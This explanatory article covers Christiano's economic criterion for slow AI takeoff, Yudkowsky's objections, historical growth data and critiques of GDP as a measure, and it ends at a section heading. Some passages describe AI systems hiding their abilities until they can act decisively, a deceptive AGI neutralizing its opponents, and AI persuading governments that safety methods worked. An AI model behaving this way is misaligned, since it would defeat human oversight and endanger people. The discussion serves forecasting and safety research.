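# Christiano's slow-takeoff criterion: a four-year doubling of world output before any one-year doubling

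## What the criterion says and why Christiano proposed it

In writing about artificial intelligence, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from a modest influence on the world to an overwhelming one. People disagree about how long takeoff will last and, often without noticing, about what to measure. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. He called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. In February 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed measuring takeoff by economic growth instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents both definitions.

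Christiano's criterion uses world output, also called gross world product (GWP), which is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. In *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Christiano's blog, Christiano expected "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" to come before "the first 1 year interval" in which it doubles. The essay adds in brackets that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling, and so on. Takeoff is slow if the doublings happen in this order, and fast if world output doubles within a single year without an earlier four-year doubling.

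Doublings convert easily into yearly growth. An economy that doubles in *n* years at a steady pace grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year.

| Time to double | Steady yearly growth |
|---|---|
| about 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The top row is roughly where the world is now. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, so even the "slow" branch needs the whole world to grow about six times as fast as it does today for four years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which quotes Christiano's sentence in full, gives a toy example of what could drive such growth. If automated factories can build their own equivalent in two years, and three quarters of them work at making more factories, the stock multiplies by 1.75 every two years. That is growth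 of 32% a year, which doubles the stock in about two and a half years, between the test's one-year and four-year thresholds.

The word "slow" has caused a good deal of confusion. A takeoff that unfolds over a few years would count as moderate, not slow, on Bostrom's scale. Christiano's claim was about the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. In the essay's words, slow takeoff means that "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner". Here "sooner" means earlier relative to the arrival of very powerful AI, not closer to today, so two people could both expect AGI in 2040 and still disagree about whether 2037 will look like an ordinary year. One reader wrote in a post titled *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*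 that they had long understood the phrase to mean a takeoff that takes more calendar time, and argued that a smooth takeoff might well take less time than an abrupt one.

The essay also treats an intelligence explosion as very likely. Christiano used the term to mean recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next, and wrote that it "will lead to runaway growth", in a passage Alexander's account quotes. The disagreement is about how growth rises before then. In Christiano's picture of a fast takeoff, yearly growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% without spending time near 30%, whereas in a slow takeoff it stays around 30% for some time and people notice.

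### The argument for expecting a slow takeoff

The essay's argument is short enough to state as premises. Most of its wording appears in the transcript of a debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the fast-takeoff view, went through the essay passage by passage.

1. Before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one.
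2. The slightly worse one would also transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
3. The gap between the two is likely to be years, rather than months or decades.

If all three hold, very fast growth comes before extreme growth, and the four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling.

The first premise is nearly a truism on its own, but Christiano also gave an economic argument for it. For most goals, a slightly worse version is easier to achieve, so if many people are trying and the worse version is almost as valuable, someone will achieve it first. Christiano applies this to the cost of training. Suppose a developer can raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half as much for an AI that would "merely radically transform the world", and to collect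 six months of enormous profits. The argument applies to crowded, well-funded fields and is much weaker where a handful of people work on something that nobody else believes in. Christiano was relying on people seeing AGI coming and investing heavily.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Christiano thought the general pattern had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, because no nearly-as-good bomb had done nearly as much damage the year before. He also granted that the best argument on the other side was the comparison of humans with chimps, which are close relatives with wildly different effects on the planet. Someone who thinks AI resembles those two cases can accept the first premise and still expect a fast takeoff.

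The essay presents its third premise as a judgment more than a proof, but Christiano explained some of the reasoning in the 2021 debate. He argued that AI gets gradually more useful at any given kind of work until its output matches what people produce. The time from then until takeoff depends on how long AI takes to double its impact, which he guessed was about a year, not weeks. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If some system can "foom" (slang for explosive self-improvement) in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could do it in a month, "so that would have been the one to foom". On this view, AI is about as fast as human researchers when it overtakes them, so nothing is happening in seconds at that point.

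Christiano's example of the gap was an AI too weak to produce 100% growth but strong enough for, say, 50%. Suppose an economy growing at 3% a year steps up to 50% and later to 100%. It completes a four-year doubling before the 100% phase begins if the 50% phase lasts about eighteen months. Two years at 50% would be enough on their own, since they multiply output by 2.25. One year would be too short, because three years at 3% followed by one at 50% raise output by only 64%. The conclusion therefore wouldn't follow if premise three said "months" instead of "years".

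Christiano cared about takeoff speed because it affects planning. World output was meant as an indicator of other large effects, including military advantage, though whether it is a good indicator is disputed. If output growth accelerates early, incredibly powerful AI arrives in a world where strange things are already happening and "probably everyone is already freaking out". Christiano thought many people in AI safety were planning for a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. In a slow takeoff, researchers have some time to test safety methods on real systems, and policy-makers have some time to understand what is happening. But Christiano warned that the process would still take only a few years, in a world changing very quickly, and that people could easily fail if they had not prepared.

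Alexander argues that in a fast takeoff, researchers must work out the theory of alignment in advance, without seeing the AI it must apply to, and whoever builds the first such AI controls the outcome. A slow takeoff, he says, offers many chances to influence events but no single point of control, so effort should shift toward steering governments and companies.

### Which growth paths pass

The word "before" in Christiano's sentence can be read two ways. On the strict reading, the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling starts. On the loose reading, it only has to end before the one-year doubling ends.

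The loose and strict readings give the same result for most growth paths, but not all. Suppose world output grows by 3%, 3%, 3%, 84% and 150% in five successive years, at a steady rate within each year. Starting from 100, the year-end levels are 103, 106.1, 109.3, 201.1 and 502.7. The four-year doubling finishes at about 3.99 years, and the first one-year doubling runs from about 3.27 to 4.27 years. The takeoff is slow on the loose reading, because the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling ends, but fast on the strict reading, because the four-year doubling ends well after the one-year doubling starts. Someone with only the year-end figures would call the takeoff slow on either reading, because they would see output double over years one to four and the first one-year doubling in year five.

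The loose reading excludes almost nothing. When a one-year doubling ends, output is twice its level of a year earlier. If the economy grew at all over the three years before that year, output is by then more than twice its level of four years earlier, so some four-year doubling finished slightly sooner, perhaps by minutes. Even a takeoff that happened over a weekend would count as slow. Only the strict reading can separate Christiano's view from Yudkowsky's.

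Which smooth paths pass the strict one? The essay holds that each of the usual arguments for fast takeoff is consistent with "continuously accelerating hyperbolic growth". Hyperbolic growth is growth whose rate rises as output rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. David Roodman, who studied the long acceleration of world output for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, observed that any system of this kind is inherently unstable and could end in implosion as easily as in explosion. The standard formula makes output proportional to

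1/(*T* − *t*)^*k*

where *t* is the date, *T* is the date at which the formula would reach infinity, and *k* is a positive number that sets the shape of the curve. Nobody need believe in the infinity. The formula only has to describe the stretch before physical limits bite.

The following derivation is not Christiano's. If *r* = *T* − *t* is the time remaining, output doubles when *r* shrinks to *r*/2^(1/*k*). Each doubling therefore starts with 2^(1/*k*) times as much time remaining as the next, and takes 2^(1/*k*) times as long. The doubling immediately before the first one that takes exactly one year therefore takes 2^(1/*k*) years. The strict reading holds if that figure is at most four, which means *k* is at least 1/2. If *k* is smaller, the strict reading fails, because that doubling takes more than four years and earlier ones take even longer.

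With *k* = 1, successive doublings take 4 years, then 2, then 1, so the path passes, with the four-year doubling ending two years before the one-year doubling starts. With *k* = 1/2, a one-year doubling directly follows a four-year doubling, which is the borderline case. With *k* = 1/3, a one-year doubling directly follows an eight-year doubling, and the path fails. Since the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings is constant along the curve, a path that passes the four-and-one test also passes the eight-and-two test, which is presumably why Christiano could write "similarly" without further explanation.

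The threshold can also be described in terms of the growth rate, which under this formula is proportional to output raised to the power 1/*k*. Doubling output therefore doubles the growth rate at *k* = 1 and quadruples it at *k* = 1/2. In the 2021 debate, Christiano imagined AI research speeding up with doubling times of 12, 6 and then 3 months. This is the *k* = 1 pattern, but applied to AI progress rather than the world economy.

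This also shows that the criterion does not quite test continuity, although people often describe it that way. The curve with *k* = 1/3 has no jumps but still counts as fast, and an economy that grew at 19% a year for four years would pass the test even if output then jumped overnight.

Christiano later offered a simpler model that gives nearly the same boundary, in a comment on a post called *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. The post argued that AI could progress gradually and yet barely register in GDP until it was about to become transformative. In Christiano's model, AI substitutes perfectly for people, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles in one year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because the total goes from 2 units to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81 of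 human output, so the total rose from 1.01 units to 2 over those four years. That is slightly less than a doubling, but any ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so the path meets the criterion.

Tripling is close to the limit, however. If AI output quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI has reached only half of human output, and world output has risen by only about half over the preceding four years. When writing the comment, Christiano believed that the economic output of AGI-like systems was growing more than threefold a year. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was still possible mainly because people and AI are not perfect substitutes. Where they complement each other, they produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, so AI noticeably affects total output while it is still small, and the rise is spread over more years.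 Another participant in the discussion thought this effect was too weak to matter, but said they would consider slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind on this point.

### The historical record and the factor of four

A natural defence of the four-to-one ratio would be that world output has never sped up by more than a factor of four between one doubling and the next, so a fast takeoff would break with all of economic history. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) tested this claim. The researchers used estimates of gross world product from Wikipedia, most of which come from a series that the economist J. Bradford DeLong compiled in 1998. For each date, they calculated how long output had taken to double, then checked whether it had already doubled within four times as many years before that doubling began. This applies the strict reading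 of the criterion, in which the slower doubling must finish before the faster one starts, to doublings of any length.

They found two exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling in as few as 24,000 years. The second exception coincides with the start of farming, around 9000 BC. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception. The period after 1300 came close to being one, because output doubled within 300 years although it had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before. But output had doubled during the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and part of the rise after 1300 was recovery from a fall between 1100 and 1300.

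The data are too weak to support firm conclusions. AI Impacts had so few figures for the older exception that they had to extrapolate. Late in the preceding period, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. At that pace, the $1.8 billion increase needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The early numbers seem to be mostly population estimates multiplied by a roughly constant income per head. An error of a factor of two in any one of them would be as large as the doubling in question. The write-up also has a May 2020 warning that the underlying spreadsheet was "temporarily wrong", which was still there after the last update that September.

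The finding changed what Christiano was prepared to claim. In a later online discussion, he said the threshold was set roughly to break any plausible quantitative precedent. When another participant pointed to the two ancient cases, Christiano conceded, "Yeah, I think this was wrong." He remained somewhat sceptical of the numbers and suspected that future revisions would soften those early accelerations, but allowed that a factor of four still wouldn't look that crazy. He no longer remembered exactly where the four came from, but thought he had probably looked at the same series of historical estimates. He amended his description to say that the threshold was intended to be faster than historical precedent, but probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

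## Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky typed his reactions to *Takeoff Speeds* into a chat channel as he read it. Christiano joined in that evening, the two argued past midnight, and the transcript came out in November. Some of Christiano's replies come from the essay, where he had anticipated several of the objections.

Yudkowsky rejected the essay's picture of a fast takeoff, in which growth leaps to 3,000%. In the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript, he mainly forecast that growth would stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thought world output "wants to stay on a track" because the economy absorbs most disturbances, but that an AGI able to build its own molecular machinery could leave that track with nothing to push it back.

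If Yudkowsky is right, neither of Christiano's doublings would ever appear in economic statistics. Yudkowsky was willing to count an AI "consuming and transforming the solar system" over a few days as the first one-year doubling. He expected no four-year doubling before it, so his scenario is a fast takeoff under Christiano's criterion. He called the lack of an earlier four-year doubling "massively overdetermined", meaning that he had several reasons to expect it, each sufficient on its own.

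Yudkowsky's objections target different parts of Christiano's view. His general complaint was that Christiano expected technology to convert smoothly into cognition, and cognition into impact. A critic could accept that the technology improves gradually but deny that its abilities do, or accept both and deny that world output will reflect those improvements.

### Precursors with little impact

Christiano's argument works only if a slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much as the best one. Yudkowsky replied that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability of a later system with all 20, let alone 95% of its effect. He said chimps have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of humanity's impact on the environment. He added that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled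 10% as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, he said, but none that "flew but 80% slower".

The chimp comparison took up the most argument. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander explains why it is awkward for Christiano. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimp and from chimp to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Alexander also scales evolution's timeline to AI's, though he admits the exercise is forced. Humans and chimps shared a common ancestor seven million years ago, out of about 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. A chimp-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so a one-year gap between chimp-level and human-level AI would mean a fast takeoff.

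The essay replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for usefulness in technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so a simple change could improve those abilities enormously once selection happened to favour it. AI developers want usefulness from the start and will adopt any easy change that adds a lot of it. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs great products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales jump when it finally opens one, but a company that cared about profit would have done so years earlier.

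Yudkowsky granted that the path to general ability should look "at least somewhat different" when people are aiming for it. But evolution got from chimp-like abilities to human ones by adding fairly few genes. He concluded that with some possible designs, a small change produces "a lump of capability", even when the designers are aiming at usefulness.

The comparison between humans and chimps shows that a small design change can open up many kinds of work at once, but not that AI developers will find such a change before less general systems have had years to affect the economy. Yudkowsky himself allowed that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, somewhat favors gradual progress. Alexander concluded that the comparison is weak evidence.

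One of Yudkowsky's technological examples was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He pointed out that it contained little that was new and still broke the trend in Go-playing strength. Christiano answered that such jumps happen when a large lab enters a field previously led by individual programmers. A week later he estimated that DeepMind's best Go program had arrived about ten years ahead of trend, having first said nearer five. The jump was therefore big even by his own estimate, and his defence depends on Go having been a small field.

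He similarly said that the Wright Flyer needed a great deal of improvement before it mattered, and that aviation had become an industry by then. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who joined the later conversations, explained that hardly anyone before the Wrights was trying to increase the height flown by a powered aircraft, while many people were trying to reduce the cost of travel per mile. The first flight was a jump in height but made no immediate difference to cost. Christiano's claim covers only qualities that many well-funded people are already trying to improve, so famous inventions don't refute it unless their inventors faced that kind of competition.

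### Regulation, concealment and output

Yudkowsky doubted that regulation and other barriers would let AI raise output much, even if it gradually became more useful. He said people can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the wait is for trials and approval, so an AI that designs one in an hour would save almost no time. A company might develop the technology for a true self-driving car, he argued, but end the world a few years before regulators would have approved it. Even flawless machine translation would leave some barriers to trade and migration, because not all of them are about language.

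Yudkowsky also noted that governments already reject policies that could greatly increase output, such as open borders and more housebuilding. If building houses is illegal, he argued, "so will be AIs building houses!" In his view, cleverness succeeds in the economy only when there is enough of it to get round the rules. He asked how a general AI revolution could then happen without an AI able to overthrow governments.

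Christiano's answer was "factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines", along with computers and everything else in a data center. Some jurisdictions might refuse to build these things, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders and that its regulators make the same mistakes "with an almost perfect precision". Christiano added that wide adoption doesn't have to involve many people. Google was then about 1% of the US economy, and he imagined it and its peers growing to 10% or 20%.

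Christiano's reply requires enormous growth in places that permit it, even though AI need not reach housing or medicine. Suppose the industries open to AI make up a tenth of world output, and everything else grows by 3% a year. For total output to double in four years, those industries must grow almost tenfold, or about 77% a year. If they start at a fifth of output, they must grow to about five and a half times their initial size. Factories and power lines require permits too, though a single large country willing to grant them could make a considerable difference.

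Yudkowsky also expected little sign in the statistics because AI might hide what it can do. An AI able to conceal 95% of what its actions mean would hold back for fear of discovery until it could conceal everything, so a small gain in ability could suddenly change its behaviour. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, its best plan is to avoid attention for a year.

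Strategic deception by AI could hide the last stretch before takeoff. But this applies only to AI already capable of such deception, and doesn't explain why weaker systems would have failed to raise output in earlier years. For those years, Yudkowsky has to rely on regulation or another of his objections.

Alexander calls the disagreements over regulation and concealment "contingent" because either factor could keep output looking ordinary until the end, even if Christiano is right that AI improves gradually. His criterion could then fail.

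### Self-improvement and critical mass

Christiano's essay says that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes great at it. Yudkowsky accepted the order but not the implied timing. He complained that Christiano was treating "before" as five years before, when it could just as well mean five days. He argued that humans went from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI in the last 10,000 years, an eyeblink on evolution's timescale.

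Yudkowsky's main comparison was with a nuclear pile, the earliest kind of reactor. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number that go on to split another atom. He contrasted factors of 0.999 and 1.001. Starting from a million neutrons, the first leaves about 45 after 10,000 rounds and the second gives about 22 billion. He agreed that somebody had an almost critical pile before the first critical one, but only "one hour earlier."

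A commenter on the transcript thought the nuclear analogy was poor. The amount of fissile material sets the multiplication factor, but a separate quantity, the number of neutrons, grows explosively. With AI, the quantity that grows also sets the pace of growth.

The comparison can still be adapted to AI research, though neither man made this calculation. Suppose each improvement made by people lets AI find *r* more, and each of those leads to another *r*. If *r* is below 1, each human improvement yields 1/(1 − *r*) improvements in total, counting itself. That is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

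So there is a threshold, as Yudkowsky says, but there is also a warning before it. If the follow-on improvements come quickly, AI research would already be running at ten times its human pace when *r* was still 10% below the threshold. Whether anyone could use the warning depends on how long *r* takes to rise. Christiano's expectation requires the rise to take years. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, *r* rises much faster because a lab sees promising results from an AI that is redesigning itself and immediately gives it ten times the computing power.

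Christiano expected takeoff to take years because of the crossover argument, which holds that AI will overtake human researchers when the two are about equally fast. He compared this with human culture, which he expected to have overtaken biological evolution when the two were moving at similar speeds. He asked why AI would take over only once it could double its capability in ten seconds, when an AI that needed a year to do so would already have matched people.

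Yudkowsky questioned the measurement. He asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been "exactly as fast as evolutionary optimization", and what the vertical axis would be on a graph of AI progress. Christiano offered some candidates, such as the falling amount of computation needed for a given task. Yudkowsky said that would be cool to measure but might not be relevant to anything important. The lack of an agreed measure weakens both arguments. Christiano needs one that captures the ability to improve AI, not just one that rises smoothly, and Yudkowsky's threshold is equally hard to locate without one.

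Christiano also conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, refused or were unable to use it to speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds. AI's unused potential would build up during a long delay. The crossover argument therefore assumes that labs use AI in their own research about as soon as it is useful there.

Unlike the objection about regulation, the threshold objection directly challenges the claim that AI will improve gradually. If it is right, the dangerous part of AI's improvement may be over before the economy has had time to double, even with no regulation.

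### A prototype at the edge of the field

Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to be a research prototype, far ahead of anything on sale. He thought many important technologies had come from places where few people were looking. The world spent heavily on vehicles before the Wright Flyer and on weapons before the atomic bomb, but little of that money went towards either invention. Similarly, other companies were investing billions in better software when a team of about 15 people built AlphaGo.

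Yudkowsky used the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", things that people could know but most don't yet, to argue that Christiano had to assume AGI would involve no large secret. In that case, nobody could spend a billion dollars on the key approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it, because everyone would already know about it.

Christiano replied that AI would be a very different field by then. He put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected it to reach trillions. Anyone hoping to repeat AlphaGo would be "competing with an industry that has invested trillions in cumulative R&D", and the leading projects would already have made the easy gains. He also thought it unlikely that a technique crucial for general problem-solving would be useless for everything else people were doing with machine learning, "since it's all the same stuff".

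But a large budget doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked in the right place, which is what Yudkowsky's history is about. Christiano's remark that it is all the same stuff is a better reply to him than the size of the budget. If the decisive technique improves ordinary products, thousands of well-paid people have a reason to find a weak version of it early, but they may not if its value becomes clear only when someone builds a very unusual system.

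Another commenter pointed out that Christiano's slow takeoff is compatible with many medium-sized secrets, each worth perhaps a billion dollars, that different groups discover at different times. It excludes only a single secret that brings both 30% growth and complete mastery of the solar system. The researcher Carl Shulman later argued that past discoveries, including those in computer science, had been spread out enough for their effects to average out. He said that a huge leap from one algorithm just as AI began to speed up its own development would be a "separate, additional miracle".

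Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from a previous high of $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, because competitors would have had no time to explore the field at the new scale.

### How many things have to go right

Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gathered the objections into a single argument in the discussion that followed. Speaking for what he took to be Yudkowsky's view, he said Christiano's forecast was unlikely because so many things had to be true together. There must be a one-year doubling at some point, and a four-year doubling must come before it. For that to happen:

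1. AI capable of driving the four-year doubling must be achievable before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.
2. That AI must not itself lead to superintelligence in under four years.
3. Superintelligence must not arrive within those four years by some other route.
4. Researchers must actually choose to develop the economically useful AI first.
5. People must put it to work on large gains across much of the economy.
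6. Regulators must let them.

Bensinger added that there might be other conditions, such as the first groups with this technology wanting to transform the economy rather than concentrate on basic research or safety. He predicted that Yudkowsky's answer would look roughly like this, and the reply in the thread was "Affirmed." Another participant said the list matched their understanding of Yudkowsky. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo cited Bensinger's reasons for thinking a fast takeoff more likely under Christiano's output test than under an intuitive definition.

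A long list of conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is if the conditions tend to hold together, as these six do. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance, all six would hold only about 26% of the time. But if AI can double the economy in four years, developers have a strong reason to build it, companies have a strong reason to use it, and governments that block it fall behind those that don't. Bensinger recognised that certain assumptions about society and technology would make several of the conditions hold at once. He said Yudkowsky considered those assumptions either unsupported or contradicted by experience.

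The second and third conditions are harder for Christiano to dismiss because they concern timing. Even if AI improved smoothly, customers were eager and regulators were helpful, AI could still reach superintelligence before four years of rapid growth had passed. Christiano agreed that a very early arrival would violate some of his assumptions. Someone can therefore accept nearly everything he says about gradual progress and still reject his forecast about output.

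### The same near-term predictions

Yudkowsky and Christiano expected very different futures but disagreed little about the next few years. Yudkowsky summed up his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as one in which smooth growth eventually ends the world smoothly. Both would extend existing trends over the short term. Neither would have been especially surprised if Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, had failed to make much money, and both thought useful products such as better translation could arrive before AGI.

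Christiano had assumed that someone who believed in sudden leaps in AI would also expect sudden leaps in revenue, with unknown companies releasing enormously profitable products. By the end of the night, he understood that Yudkowsky did not. Yudkowsky thought a small, unknown group might suddenly produce a system able to end the world, but that regulatory bureaucracy would stop such a group from suddenly making a fortune with one.

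This removed what Christiano called the only general way to tell whether an advance was a big deal that people cared about. He complained that Yudkowsky's model predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand", and said Yudkowsky could not then claim credit whenever events looked surprising. Yudkowsky answered that Christiano's forecast had the reverse problem, because its early signs could appear without its conclusion following. They kept looking for a question that would distinguish their views sooner, and eventually settled on how soon an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

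## Whether GDP can measure an AI takeoff

Someone can agree with Christiano about how AI will improve and still doubt that world output is the thing to watch. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that people might lose control of events years before growth accelerates, and that growth is in any case a poor guide to the things that make takeoff speed matter. (GDP, or gross domestic product, is a single country's output, but people in this debate often use the term for the whole world's.)

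### Losing control before growth accelerates

Kokotajlo cares most about what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks this is more likely to be a drawn-out period than a single day. By faster growth, he means something like 9% a year or more. Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI's abilities, but each depends on its own set of abilities and follows them after its own delay. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together therefore has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar.

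He lists several ways the point of no return could come first. One is a fast takeoff of Yudkowsky's kind. In others, taking power requires less than transforming the economy. Automating much of the world's work takes AI that is cheaper than workers, but a single system costing a million dollars a day could direct a political faction from behind the scenes. New products need testing, factories and customers, which can take years, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two. If the method meant to make an AI safe had failed, the AI might not need to conquer anything, only to persuade governments that the method had worked. Many respected people would already be saying that it had.

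Some of the scenarios don't require a scheming AI. Rival superpowers might keep their best systems off the market, persuasion tools might wreck public debate about AI risk, or someone might cause a catastrophe with tools that could never have made the world richer. Research tools might also improve so quickly that a dangerous successor exists before anyone has widely deployed the earlier ones.

A list like this gets stronger as it gets longer, since only one scenario has to happen. But many of the entries share the assumption that useful AI takes years to spread through the economy while dangerous AI acts quickly. Christiano disputed it. In a later review of the post, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each system in the months or years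 before a much better one appeared. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but largely kept his view.

His historical precedent was weaker. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and Kokotajlo thought other societies could by then do little to change the outcome. Yet world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850. A commenter replied that Britain's population had grown by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, up from 0.14% in the previous five centuries, which was itself fast by earlier standards. Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced countries' output would be a better measure than world output, and that the precedent supported him less than he had thought.

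### What people want from a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo would not judge takeoff by growth even if growth did accelerate first. He would call a takeoff slower the more of these conditions hold in the period leading up to the point of no return:

- Smaller AI failures happen first, and people can learn from them.
- The leading systems differ from one another, instead of all being variants of one model.
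- Alarm about AI is widespread.
- Many projects are near the frontier.
- The world is already strange, with important things happening fast.

A commenter suggested adding a foreseeability condition, meaning that nobody builds an AI with a transformative ability while most influential people think such an AI is very unlikely to be built within a year.

Kokotajlo describes two futures in which Christiano's criterion does not match these conditions. In one, AI is already profitable and frightening, but robots and other inventions take years to reach the market. A deceptive AGI then quickly neutralizes its opponents. By the time the inventions spread, much more powerful AI exists, and growth jumps from 3% to 300%. People had plenty of warning, but the takeoff is fast by Christiano's criterion. In the other, a government and a technology company requisition the country's major computing centers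 and build an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is clever enough to neutralize its opposition but too expensive to transform the economy, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is slow by the criterion, even though people lost control early and with little warning.

These stories show that the two can diverge, but not how often they would. Kokotajlo expects them to be correlated, though "probably not super strong[ly]". He also concedes that his definition lacks precise tests, but he would rather sharpen a definition that captures what people care about than keep a precise one that doesn't.

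### How output can understate AI

Inflation adjustment is one reason GDP may measure an AI takeoff poorly. Statisticians need a price index to compare output across years, and a commenter on Christiano's essay gave an example in which AI makes half of a fixed basket of goods vastly cheaper. If the basket initially costs $100, a tenfold price cut on half of it lowers its cost to $55, and a 10,000-fold cut lowers it to about $50. The same $100 then buys 1.8 baskets in the first case and 2.0 in the second, so a thousandfold difference in technology appears as a 10% difference in output.

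Modern national accounts keep updating the basket, which helps them capture the growth if people keep spending heavily on the cheap goods. If those goods kept half of all spending, a continuously updated index would turn the 10,000-fold price cut into a hundredfold rise in output. But spending usually shifts towards whatever remains scarce, which makes the measured rise much smaller. GDP can also miss gains in research, because statisticians generally value the research a company does for itself at what it costs. An AI that does a year's research for a week's wages therefore adds about a week's wages to GDP.

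Bottlenecks hold down actual output, not only its measurement. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy roughly estimates their effect. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. Under Davidson's best guess about how well one task can substitute for another, even an unlimited supply of AI doing its half would raise output no more than eightfold. If unlimited AI did all cognitive work but there were no additional machines or buildings, his "wild guess" is that GDP would rise about sixfold, while progress in computer hardware would speed up about a hundredfold. Someone watching only GDP would miss most of the change in what AI developers could do next.

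According to a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, a new technology may even reduce output and employment at first if it requires costly restructuring, as steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all did. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI forecasting, quoted the textbook in a comment on Kokotajlo's post.

If every effect of AI reached the statistics three years late, the result of Christiano's test would be the same, because the test concerns the order of two doublings. The result changes if the delay shrinks as AI improves, because the effects of weak and strong systems then reach the statistics closer together. Davidson thinks better AI may well shorten the delay.

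### An example with two sectors

This example, which none of these writers gives, shows how sensitive the criterion is to the growth of AI output. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output in year 0 and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. Suppose also that AI output is multiplied by the same factor every year, before and after year 0, and that world output is the sum of the two.

| AI output each year | Four-year doubling ends | One-year doubling starts | AI's share of output when it starts | Strict reading |
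|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | Year 4.09 | Year 4.27 | 49% | Met |
| Grows tenfold | Year 1.91 | Year 1.09 | 11% | Not met |

The dividing line between a slow and a fast takeoff is AI output growing by a factor of about 3.2 a year. AI's initial share of world output doesn't affect the classification, because starting at 0.1% instead of 1% delays both doublings by the same amount.

This gives some support to *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. On the tripling path, world output grows by roughly 5%, 9%, 19%, 42% and 86% in the first five years. That is slow by the criterion, but the first one-year doubling starts only about fifteen months after the end of the 19% year, which leaves very little time to pass a law or redesign a safety program.

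In the comment where he presented his tripling model, Christiano granted that some ways of measuring output would probably show a fast takeoff and other plausible ways a slow one. Much would depend on how people valued AI research relative to other mental work. If revenue from AGI-like systems reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI became transformative, he thought output would very likely show a slow takeoff. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend on how speculative investment in AI was valued. He suggested using the valuations that alien accountants looking at Earth might assign, which would be fair but hard to obtain.

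### The case for GDP

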